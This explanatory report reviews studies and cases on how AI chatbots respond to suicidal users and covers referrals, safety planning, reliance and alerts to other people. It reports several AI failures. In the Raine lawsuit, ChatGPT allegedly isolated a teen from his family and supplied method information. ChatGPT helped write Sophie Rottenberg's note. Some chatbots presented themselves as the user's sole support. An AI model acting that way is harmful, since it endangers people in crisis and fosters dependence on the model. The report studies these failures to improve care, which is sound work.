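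When a user's post suggested a crisis, an automated program called KokoBot showed them a list of crisis services. Half the users, chosen at random, then carried on as normal. KokoBot asked the rest how likely they were to use the services. Those who answered "very likely" could carry on straight away. Those who gave any other answer saw a menu of common reasons for not calling and could tap one to read a short reply.

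Only 21.8% of users said they were very likely to use the crisis services KokoBot offered. Of the rest, 53.1% selected "I just want to chat" as a reason, 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police, and 30.7% felt that their thoughts were too intense. Smaller groups did not trust professionals or had no phone. Five hours later, KokoBot asked users whether they had tried any of the services, and 41.3% replied. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the group with the extra exchange said yes, compared with 39.8% of the others.

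Most people did not reply, so our estimate of the effect depends on what we assume about them. Here are the results for 1,000 people who see the list of services, under two assumptions.

| Assumption | Use a service without the exchange | Use a service with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who did not reply behaved like those who did | 398 | 489 | 91 |
| Nobody who did not reply used a service | 161 | 205 | 44 |

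The first row applies the two percentages to 1,000 people. For the second, about 130 of all 805 people in the comparison group (16.1%) reported using a service, as did about 159 of the 775 in the other group (20.5%). So the exchange led to one more person using a service for every 11 people under the first assumption, and for every 23 under the second. Either gain would be worthwhile for a few sentences of text, but the plausible range is wide. Under the first assumption, it runs from about 12 to about 180 more people per 1,000.

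The true numbers may be lower, because nobody checked whether people had contacted a service. Among those who had told KokoBot that they were not in crisis and that it had misread their post, 40.7% later said they had used one. The researchers suggest that some of these people were in crisis after all. Some users may also have said yes because it seemed to be the right answer, and those who had just discussed their reasons with KokoBot may have felt more pressure to say it.

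### A second trial with a different result

Van der Burgt and colleagues adapted the idea for the Dutch self-test and measured a more objective outcome. They recruited people who had severe suicidal thoughts and did not expect to contact the 113 crisis line. Everyone chose their main reason for not contacting it from a list. Half then read a message about that reason, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half read the site's usual advice. At the end, each person could click to exit or to go to the crisis line.

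The tailored messages did not increase the number of people who clicked through. Among those who finished, 33.1% of people who read a tailored message clicked through, compared with 35.7% of those who read the usual advice, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who read a tailored message rated themselves more likely to contact the line later (an average of 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55).

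The Dutch trial makes the Koko result harder to trust. Its messages changed what people said they would do but not what they did on the page, and the Koko trial relied entirely on what people said. But the Dutch trial could not follow people after they left the site, so some may have called later.

The two trials also tested different things. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was putting them off calling, while the comparison group on Koko wasn't asked. If asking the question produces most of the effect, the Koko trial would show a benefit and the Dutch trial would not. About a third of the Dutch participants clicked through, well above the usual figure of under 10%, although all of them had said they were unlikely to call. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Dutch participants were study volunteers and the last page presented the choice directly. A future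 trial should ask the question of only half the participants.

Other researchers have tried short exercises on social media. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* describes one that Tumblr users saw when they searched for terms such as "self-harm", and which reduced self-hate. It also cites a 2023 randomised trial by Katherine Cohen and colleagues of an exercise meant to increase the use of crisis services, and notes that few people use a crisis line when it appears without context.

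For now, a chatbot should ask the user what would make it hard to call a crisis line. The evidence that asking increases calls is weak, but the question takes one line, and the chatbot learns from the answer what the user is afraid of.

### What to say about the crisis line

Many chatbots introduce the number with "If you are in crisis", which may put off the people who most need to hear that they can call. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for not contacting a crisis line, chosen by 27% of participants, was that their problems weren't serious enough, yet all of these people had severe suicidal thoughts. It would be better to tell users that they can call even if they aren't about to attempt suicide. This is accurate, since 988 takes calls from people in emotional distress as well as people who are suicidal.

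The chatbot should say what will happen when the user contacts the crisis line. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* reports that about three in four call centers had staff shortages in a 2025 survey, so the chatbot should not promise an instant reply.

Suppose the user in the sample disclosure has told the chatbot that they don't expect to act tonight. It could continue:

> Thank you for telling me. I'd still like you to have a person to talk to. You can text or call 988 at any hour, even if you aren't about to act. A trained counsellor will ask what's going on and help you think about how to stay safe. How likely are you to try it? What, if anything, puts you off?

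The chatbot can then respond to the reason the user gives. These replies draw on the reasons people chose in the two trials, but nobody has tested the exact wording.

| The user's reason | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| "It's not serious enough" | Thoughts of suicide are serious enough, and you can call before things get worse |
| "I just want to chat" | You can text them, much as you're texting me, and a person will answer |
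| "My thoughts are too intense" | Many people who call have felt close to acting, and the counsellors expect to hear about it |
| "They can't help me" | Have you tried them before? What happened? |
| "I'd rather solve it myself" | You can still decide what to do, and they can help you think it through |

A user who fears police involvement needs a longer answer, because the chatbot has to be honest about what the crisis line may do. If the user says they are very likely to call, the chatbot should stop asking questions and let them call.

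### When to offer it

The chatbot should acknowledge the user and give the crisis line number in the same reply, then ask about obstacles to calling. KokoBot used this order, so nobody had to explain themselves before seeing where to get help. This order also fits the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, in which the most popular reply acknowledged the user and then gave standard resources.

When a user wishes to be dead but has shown no intention to act, giving a crisis line number is less urgent. The chatbot can ask a question first and give the number in its next reply. A user who never writes back won't see the number, so a cautious company may prefer to include it in the first reply, in one short line.

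### Which services to offer

The 988 crisis line does not serve users in the UK or Nigeria. KokoBot changed its list according to the user's country and the kind of problem, and a chatbot can do the same if it knows where the user is. If it doesn't, it should ask, and meanwhile tell anyone in immediate danger to contact their local emergency services.

The company also has to keep the chatbot's crisis line details up to date. Until July 2025, callers to 988 could press 3 to reach a counsellor trained to support LGBTQ+ young people. AJMC reports that the option has ended, and in April 2026 the government gave the Associated Press no immediate timetable for restoring it. A chatbot that relies on its training data may still direct a teenager to it. The company should keep a list of services and have a person check it regularly, and the chatbot should take numbers only from that list.

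A chatbot should display a crisis text line as prominently as a phone line. In a study by Jaroszewski and colleagues, 14% to 19% of respondents said they had used a crisis text line, and only about 5% said they had used a suicide hotline. Koko's users were mostly young and used to typing, as many chatbot users are. Someone who shares a bedroom or lives with the person they are afraid of may also be unable to talk out loud.

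The chatbot should offer a friend or relative as well, and can help with the first message:

> Is there anyone you'd feel safe telling that you're having a bad night? You don't have to explain everything. I can help you write the first line.

The chatbot should ask whom the user feels safe talking to and not assume that family is safe. One of Ajmani's respondents had not come out as LGBTQ+ and lived among people they described as homophobic, and another had only a boyfriend for support and had just fallen out with him. For users like these, and for anyone whose friends are asleep, a crisis line counselor may be the only person available that night.

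## Continuing the conversation after the user declines help

Many users, like those on Koko who just wanted to chat, will turn down the crisis line and ask to keep talking. Help negation may make this more common among people with more severe suicidal thoughts, so a rule that covers only the conversation up to the first referral leaves out much of the conversation with the users at greatest risk.

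### Ten declined referrals and a change of subject

Nepal and colleagues designed their scripts to test what chatbots do after a user declines help. They wrote 15 opening messages, five each expressing a wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide and an intention to act. They sent each message ten times to each of 17 chatbots, for 150 conversations per chatbot and 2,550 in all.

When a reply contained a referral, the scripted user declined it, up to ten times and in different words each time, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." After the tenth refusal, or as soon as a reply contained no referral, the user asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history. The researchers defined "persistence" as the number of times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped referring. They counted any referral, from an urgent instruction to call 988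 to a passing suggestion to be near other people.

In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply contained a referral, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific service. Average persistence after the user declined ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots dropped the referral at the user's first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still gave a referral after the user had declined ten times.

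The table shows six of the chatbots. The first and last columns of figures give shares of conversations, and the others give shares of the replies sent while the user was declining help.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten declines | Asked about safety | Advised making surroundings safer | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 99% |
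| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 11% | 0% | 26% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 65% | 98% | 83% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98% | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 29% | 100% | 76% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral in different words every time but almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply and urged the user to seek outside help in only 2.6% of replies.

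A low persistence score doesn't always mean that a chatbot has stopped referring the user to help. The script changed the subject at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot scored zero if it asked what had happened, even if it would have returned to the crisis line one message later. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest score, but it referred the user again in 76% of conversations after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also stopped referring the user early, resumed in 1.3%.

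Severity affected persistence less than it should have. Persistence averaged 3.0 when the user had wished to be dead and 4.3 when the user intended to act, a small gap compared with the gap between chatbots. The chatbots did respond to severity after the change of subject, when they referred the user again in 40% of conversations that had opened with a wish to be dead and 68% of those that had opened with an intention to act.

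The researchers also compared five pairs of consecutive versions and found changes that a test of the first reply alone would have missed. The newer version persisted less in all five pairs, but the drop was large only in OpenAI's two, where average persistence fell by about half. In the Gemini pair it fell slightly from near the maximum, and in both Claude pairs it was already close to zero. Repeat referrals after the change of subject did not fall in every pair. Claude Opus 5.5 made them more often than Claude Opus 5 (76% against 59%), while GPT-6 Luna made them less often than GPT-5.6 Luna (55% against 89%).

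### Why repeating the number isn't persuasion

Gatekeeper training teaches people to persuade someone to accept help by finding out what is stopping them and working on it together. A chatbot skips this step if it keeps repeating the crisis line or drops the subject. Dropping the subject also abandons the training's aim, which is to connect the person to help.

Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. The most persistent chatbots wrote most of those replies, but weighting every chatbot equally raises the figure only to about 3%. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, asked most often, in 12.2% of its replies. The scripted user had even given some reasons. The third time they declined help, they said that talking to someone else wouldn't fix anything, and the fifth time, that nobody would understand them.

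Chatbots that stopped referring users to outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. The correlation was −0.80, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. When one user first declined help, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about safety but didn't mention any outside source of help. Gatekeepers learn to connect people with other support, because a person who relies mainly on the gatekeeper has nobody when the gatekeeper goes home.

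The size of that correlation is somewhat uncertain. Twelve of the 17 chatbots came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the correlation partly reflects differences between those companies. A language model also coded the replies, and of the ten judgments that the researchers analysed, it agreed least with a human rater on whether the chatbot presented itself as the user's support. It found this in 35% of a sample of replies, while three other models found it in between 15% and 28%.

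Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how often a chatbot should bring up outside help again. They also point out that programs to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behavior, so better persuasion may achieve less than gatekeeper training implies. There is some evidence that repetition has drawbacks. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81.2% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of those people said a chatbot should not respond that way. People who got such replies more often also reported worse outcomes, such as stronger urges to harm themselves (a correlation of 0.37).

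If the user doesn't intend to act on suicidal thoughts soon, the chatbot should accept the first "no" and ask what is stopping them from accepting help. It can bring up the crisis line again when it has something new to offer, such as texting, if the user has said they hate talking on the phone. If the user does intend to act soon, the chatbot should include a way to reach a person in every reply and keep trying different options.

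A user who changes the subject may be tired of talking about suicide, and a few minutes on another topic, such as medieval history, might do them good. The chatbot should follow the change of subject and ask once, before the conversation ends, how the user is feeling. GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies about medieval history, which would wear out most people. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in 0.7%, even though a third of the users had said that they were going to kill themselves. The chatbot should ask those users directly whether they are safe before it answers their history questions.

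### What to do with the time

A safety plan can serve both the user's wish to keep talking and clinicians' wish for the user to reach another person. It is a short written list that a suicidal person makes with a helper and follows when the thoughts get stronger. The list covers, in order, their warning signs, things they can do alone, people and places that distract them, people they could ask for help, professionals and crisis lines, and ways to make their surroundings safer. Someone who has just declined to call anybody can start with what they can do alone.

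Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied safety plans at nine emergency departments in American veterans' hospitals. At five of them, staff made a plan with each suicidal patient and called them afterwards, while the other four gave their usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of the patients with plans showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of the others. The patients with plans were also more likely to attend outpatient treatment. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the phone calls, which a chatbot would not make.

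A meta-analysis by Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, pooled six studies with 3,536 participants. People who had made a safety plan were 43% less likely to show suicidal behavior than people in the comparison groups, but the plans had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts. A user may therefore finish a good safety plan feeling just as suicidal as before, and a company that judged the conversation by the user's mood at the end could wrongly conclude that the conversation had failed.

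Chatbots are least consistent on the part of the plan that involves making the user's surroundings safer. GPT-5.6 Luna told users to move away from, lock up or hand over anything they might use to harm themselves in 97.3% of its replies to a declined referral, while Grok 4.7 never did. There is evidence that restricting access to means prevents suicide, which is a good reason to give this advice to anyone with active thoughts of suicide. The chatbot can do so without naming a method or asking the user to name one.

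The chatbot can also help the user write to someone they trust. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest helping the user choose a safe person, draft a short request, ask whether that person is free, or rehearse saying something difficult. They cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how much trouble helping would cause them. If the same is true in a suicidal crisis, a user who is afraid of being a burden may be wrong about it, and will find out only by asking. The researchers warn that the experiments don't show this for people in crisis or in unsafe relationships.

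Helping users organise their thoughts may also be worthwhile. Of the fifteen chatbot behaviors in the survey, it correlated most strongly (0.39) with having delayed acting on suicidal or self-harm urges. Only 98 people answered that question, and those who could think clearly enough to organise their thoughts may have been in less danger to begin with.

No published trial seems to have tested whether a general-purpose chatbot can make safety plans with suicidal users, persuade them to make their surroundings safer, or help them write a message that leads to contact with a friend. Trials of specialised chatbots don't answer this, because they mostly cover people with mild to moderate symptoms. A company that adds safety planning would be relying on evidence from conversations with trained staff. Safety planning is still a better bet than open-ended sympathy, which has no comparable evidence.

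### When users come to rely on the chatbot

Continuing the conversation also has risks. Varadarajan and colleagues measured reliance on AI with four questions scored from 1 to 5. The average was only 2.04, and 21.8% of participants scored at or above the midpoint. But participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year scored almost half a standard deviation higher than the others. AI was the only support for 16.3% of participants, by their own account, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

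Three chatbot behaviors had the strongest links with reliance, after the researchers adjusted for distress, recent suicidal thoughts and how often people used AI.

| What the chatbot did | Correlation with reliance |
|---|---|
| Acted like a human therapist | 0.33 |
| Promised confidentiality | 0.28 |
| Encouraged the user to keep talking with it | 0.24 |

The correlations are modest, and the behaviors may not have caused the reliance. Someone who already depends on a chatbot may ask it to act as a therapist or promise to keep a secret. Still, leaving out the promises has little downside, and breaking them could seriously harm a user who depends on the chatbot.

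The third behavior is harder to avoid, because a chatbot that never encourages a reply has withdrawn from the conversation. It makes sense to distinguish a question with a purpose from an open invitation. "What has helped on other nights?" moves the user towards a plan, and the conversation can end when the plan is finished. "I'm always here for you" gives the user a reason to come back to the chatbot but not to seek support elsewhere. That promise may also be untrue if the company changes the model or the user reaches a usage limit.

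Safety planning is something therapists do, so it might also increase reliance on the chatbot. A trial should measure both reliance and suicidal behavior. In the meantime, the chatbot can say plainly that it is an AI and that the plan is for the user to keep and show to other people.

### Safeguards in long conversations

The scripts in the 17-chatbot study were little more than 20 user messages long. Some people send far more than that in a day, and chatbots may behave differently late in a long conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but the company did not publish results with the announcement.

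Chatbots can also become too distant in long conversations. OLMo-2-32b, for example, invited fewer replies as the clients disclosed more. A company can't assume it knows whether its chatbot will become too permissive or too distant, so it has to test conversations as long as its users' longest ones.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known dispute about continued engagement concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The two sides disagree about what ChatGPT did, what it should have done and whether it caused the death, and no court has ruled on these questions.

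The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI put engagement before safety. The company's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before releasing the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced that rule with guidance, quoted in TIME, that the chatbot "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage or enable self-harm. The complaint alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and that ChatGPT drew him away from his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side of him he let people see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend.

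The family also says that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, according to Fortune's (2025) summary of the allegations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports the claim that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

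OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts went back several years and that he had reached out to people who did not respond. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said the company tried to find fault with everyone else, including Adam.

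Both sides could be right about the referrals, because ChatGPT may have told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and also said things that made it harder for him to do so. The number of referrals doesn't show what else those replies contained or whether ChatGPT ever asked what happened when he tried to reach someone. If he did write that people had not responded, another suggestion to talk to someone was not enough, and he needed help finding a different person or telling the same person more clearly.

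A chatbot's instructions to keep the conversation going and not to enable self-harm can be compatible. Edelson told TIME that they were contradictory, but crisis counsellors do both on every call. However, a counsellor's call ends, and supervisors and colleagues can notice when one goes badly. A company that tells its chatbot never to leave the conversation relies on its safeguards to work for as long as the user keeps typing, and OpenAI has acknowledged that they may not.

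The case also shows why a chatbot should not promise confidentiality. OpenAI submitted Adam's chats to the court under seal, and by December 2025 his family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The lawsuit has moved slowly. In January 2026, a judge considered handling it jointly with other cases (Superior Court of California, 2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the cases for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product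 liability cases* (2026).

According to a legal commentary published on Mondaq earlier in 2026, the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. The court appears not to have ruled on those questions as of early December 2026, and the litigation could last for years. Companies therefore can't wait for a ruling before deciding how long a chatbot should keep talking.

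There is no evidence that ending such a conversation is safer, although many bereaved parents might want the chatbot to do so, and the user may be alone when it ends. However, the allegations and OpenAI's acknowledgment support limiting what the chatbot discusses in a long conversation. If a user keeps returning to suicide for hours, the chatbot should stop exploring the reasons for dying and focus on the safety plan and on helping the user reach a person.

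### A worked exchange

Suppose the user in the sample disclosure has seen the crisis line and said that they don't expect to act tonight. Asked how likely they are to contact 988, they write that they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. It could reply:

> We can keep talking. I'm an AI, so I can't check on you tomorrow, and it would help to have a person who can. What puts you off contacting someone tonight?

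The user says that they called a crisis line last year and felt rushed, and that their sister has enough to worry about.

> It's hard to work up to a call like that and then feel rushed. It also sounds as if you're trying to protect your sister. We can come back to both of those. On other nights like this, what has helped you get through the next hour?

This reply avoids mentioning the crisis line for one message and starts the safety plan with something the user can do alone. The user says that walking the dog helps, but that there is something in the apartment they have thought about using.

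> Thank you for telling me. You don't have to say what it is. Could you give it to someone tonight, or put it where you can't easily get to it? And are you any closer to acting on these thoughts than when we started talking?

The user is no closer to acting. They say that they feel safe with their sister and that she could take it, but they don't know how to ask.

> You could send her this: "I'm having a bad night and I've been thinking about suicide. I don't expect to do anything tonight, but could you come over and keep something for me?" You can change anything that doesn't sound like you. If she doesn't answer, you can text 988 and tell them you felt rushed last time. Do you want to send it now?

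The draft mentions suicide because the sister needs to know what the user is asking her to help with. If the user finds that too much, the chatbot can help them soften the wording, and they can tell her the rest when she arrives. The chatbot should also put the steps they agreed on in a short list the user can save: walk the dog, give the item to their sister, text 988 if she can't come.

Nobody has tested this exchange, and real users will be less cooperative. If the user had said in the third message that they were closer to acting, the chatbot should have set the plan aside, told them to call 988 or emergency services immediately, and asked who could be with them in the next few minutes.

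## Contacting other people, with or without consent

A user who intends to attempt suicide tonight may decline to contact anyone, and the company has to decide whether to contact someone for them. It could bring a crisis counsellor into the chat, alert a friend the user named earlier, tell a parent or send emergency services. With each successive option, the user has less say and a false alarm does more damage.

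### What companies do now

| Handoff | Who offers it | What triggers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live crisis counsellor | ChatGPT links to 988's live chat | Signs of suicidal thoughts | The user, by tapping the link |
| Contact chosen in advance | OpenAI, for adults who sign up | Software detects a possible serious safety concern | Trained reviewers |
| Parent | OpenAI, for teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's | Software detects possible thoughts of self-harm | Trained reviewers |
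| Emergency services | OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working on a process for teenagers | For example, an imminent threat to life when no parent can be reached | Undecided at the time |

ChatGPT leaves most of the handoff to 988 to the user. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, Hepburn describes a test in March 2026 in which ChatGPT displayed a box with links to call, text or start a live chat with the crisis line. The user has to tap a link, leave ChatGPT and explain everything again to a stranger. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation and ask what is going on, according to Michigan Public. No company appears to offer this, and it would require many counsellors. If one in ten of the 1.35 million people who disclose planning or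 intent each week accepted the offer, crisis services around the world would have 135,000 extra conversations a week.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the alerts for adults, which began in May. The user names another adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then look at the case, ideally within an hour, and decide whether to send a notice. The notice says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but doesn't include anything the user wrote.

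Warning the user before alerting their contact is honest and gives them a chance to call that person themselves. But a user who doesn't want to be stopped may close the chat after the warning.

Few people may know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither the reporter, who already used ChatGPT, nor her editor and several other users had heard about it from the app. A colleague who opened a new account didn't hear about it either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it replied that she might be thinking of another app. The feature doesn't work in voice mode, and heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* notes that it covers only personal accounts. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. It also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature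 to someone who types about suicidal thoughts, but a friend invited at that point may not accept in time.

Parents have been able to receive alerts about their teenager's ChatGPT conversations since September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either the parent or the teenager can propose linking their accounts, and the other has to accept. If reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that these notices would probably arrive hours after the conversation. That is too slow for someone who means to act within minutes, so the chatbot still has to urge that person to call emergency services or go to someone nearby.

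Other companies seem to do less. Character.AI told Fortune (2025) that it had added a Parental Insights feature and a separate version for under-18s, but did not mention alerts about suicidal messages. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have announced a way to alert another person. In Hepburn's tests, Claude and Gemini consistently gave crisis resources, while Character.AI's took several clicks to reach.

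OpenAI's plans to involve the police drew immediate criticism. Techdirt (2025) described them as spying on users, and argued that demands to hold companies liable had produced the surveillance privacy advocates had long warned about. But as of February 2026, no company appeared to have reported a suicidal user to the police.

### What users and the public want

The people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues were split over immediate connection to a human, and about a fifth had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. People who dislike being transferred to a human may still want protection. Among participants who had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, 66% said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important to them.

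Iris Telehealth polled the public about emergencies flagged by an AI system. Iris sells remote mental health care, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people want humans involved. Particle.news' *As AI Counseling Spreads, New Survey Shows Public Wants Humans in Charge* reports that 73% wanted human providers to make the final decision, and only 8% trusted AI to act alone. As the next step, 28% chose notifying a contact selected in advance, 27% a call from a counsellor within 30 minutes, and 22% an automatic connection without permission. No option came close to a majority, and differences this small would be a poor basis for a rule even if the poll were independent.

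Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR about focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who had been suicidal themselves. They also wanted to choose, while thinking clearly, someone they could reach when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming. This is a promising way to reconcile consent with safety, because users make the choice before a crisis.

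However, members of a peer support group have already told others that they are suicidal. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who have never told anyone would respond to a chatbot's suggestion, because many of them believe they are a burden. The feature may therefore appeal most to users who already have someone to call.

### Sophie Rottenberg

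Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. For months she had used ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry and told it about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her human therapist. Her best friend found the conversations on her laptop after her death. Michigan Public reported that they ran to nearly 1,800 pages.

ChatGPT gave Sophie some sound advice. It suggested that she get professional help, make a safety plan and contact the 988 crisis line, though it isn't clear whether she ever contacted 988. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list. ChatGPT also helped write the note Sophie left. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why Sophie didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do it.

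Reiley mainly wants chatbots to have what she calls a "secondary mode", which would start when a user states a clear suicidal plan and might bring in outside help. She wants legislation because she doesn't expect companies to adopt anything that might reduce use of their products. She also said in RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'* that mental health professionals should help set the standards. In her interview with Hepburn, she acknowledged the difficulty that many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot can't report them.

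Sophie's family had one warning, in December 2024, when she rang her parents and said she had considered taking her own life. They drove to fetch her, and she convinced them that it had been a passing thought. She had already told ChatGPT that she was going to kill herself after Thanksgiving. An alert then could have reached her parents weeks before she rang them, and one in January might have shown them that she was still in danger. But a notice like the ones OpenAI now sends would have left out her plan, which was what they most needed to know.

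Today's features might not have helped Sophie. She was an adult, so parental alerts would not have applied, and she would have had to choose a trusted contact herself. She had asked ChatGPT to keep what she told it private, so she might well have chosen nobody. An alert sent without her consent could have reached her parents, but if she had known about it in advance, she might not have confided in ChatGPT either.

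In October 2025, Reiley told Scripps News that nobody can know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she hadn't had ChatGPT. By August 2026, Reiley thought that without it, more of Sophie's distress would probably have come out in her relationships, and Sophie might be alive.

In *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), Stacey Freedenthal responds to Reiley's essay about the case. Freedenthal hid her own suicidal thoughts from her parents at 25, long before chatbots existed, and thinks it is unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy. She predicts that far fewer suicidal people will confide in ChatGPT if it starts notifying the police, crisis line staff or anyone else.

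### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Nobody has tested that prediction on chatbot users, but research on therapy suggests that she is at least partly right. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts. *When the clinician becomes the manager* reports that 70% of them feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

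*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports two American surveys in which 37% to 38% of people who had been suicidal had not told their clinician. The most common reason for withholding information was embarrassment, which more than 70% gave, followed by not wanting to be judged or lectured. People also gave these reasons for withholding information about depression, abuse and sexual assault, so they may not apply equally to suicide. Still, they suggest that many people would stay silent even if a chatbot promised never to call the police.

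Not knowing the reporting rules can deter people from speaking openly as much as the rules themselves can. One student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was attending university away from home and was reluctant to be honest with a counsellor because they did not know the local reporting laws. Other young adults in the study feared that professionals would report them to the authorities or have them hospitalized.

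Some therapists explain the limits of confidentiality before they might need to break it. Clinicians interviewed for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, a study of military-affiliated clients, tell clients that suicidal thoughts alone don't necessarily lead to hospital. They also promise to discuss any decision about hospital with the client, so that it never comes as a surprise. A chatbot company can likewise tell users, before a crisis, what would make it contact someone, who that would be and how much it would tell them.

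### What an involuntary hospital stay does

Frightening some users into hiding suicidal thoughts might be worth it if involuntary hospital stays reliably protected people, but the best recent study of borderline cases found that they put people at greater risk. There were reasons to expect them to help, since a suicidal crisis may be brief and a hospital can keep the person safe and start treatment.

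*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines involuntary psychiatric evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The process often begins when a relative or friend calls a public hotline. If an official approves the request, as happens with 84% of calls, police take the person to an emergency department. A physician there can have them hospitalized for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay. Roughly 40% of stays are extended, according to the researchers' plain-language summary, *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*.

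The researchers compared the patients of physicians who hospitalize more often with the patients of physicians who hospitalize less often. Which physician a person sees is close to random, so the two groups should be similar on average, and if the first group fares worse, the extra hospital stays are probably the cause. Simply comparing people who were hospitalized with people who were released would be misleading, because physicians hospitalize those who seem most ill. The researchers' method measures the effect only on patients whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would release.

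For these patients, hospitalization raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. That is about 10 extra deaths for every 1,000 people hospitalized. Hospitalization also raised the chance of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. It reduced employment and earnings and led more people to use homeless shelters, which may explain part of the harm.

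In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer questions the study's two main assumptions: that patients are assigned to physicians at random, and that physicians affect patients only through the decision to hospitalize. The second objection is harder to answer. A physician who hospitalizes more people might also be worse at calming them or arranging their care, and harm caused by the physician would then be attributed to hospitalization.

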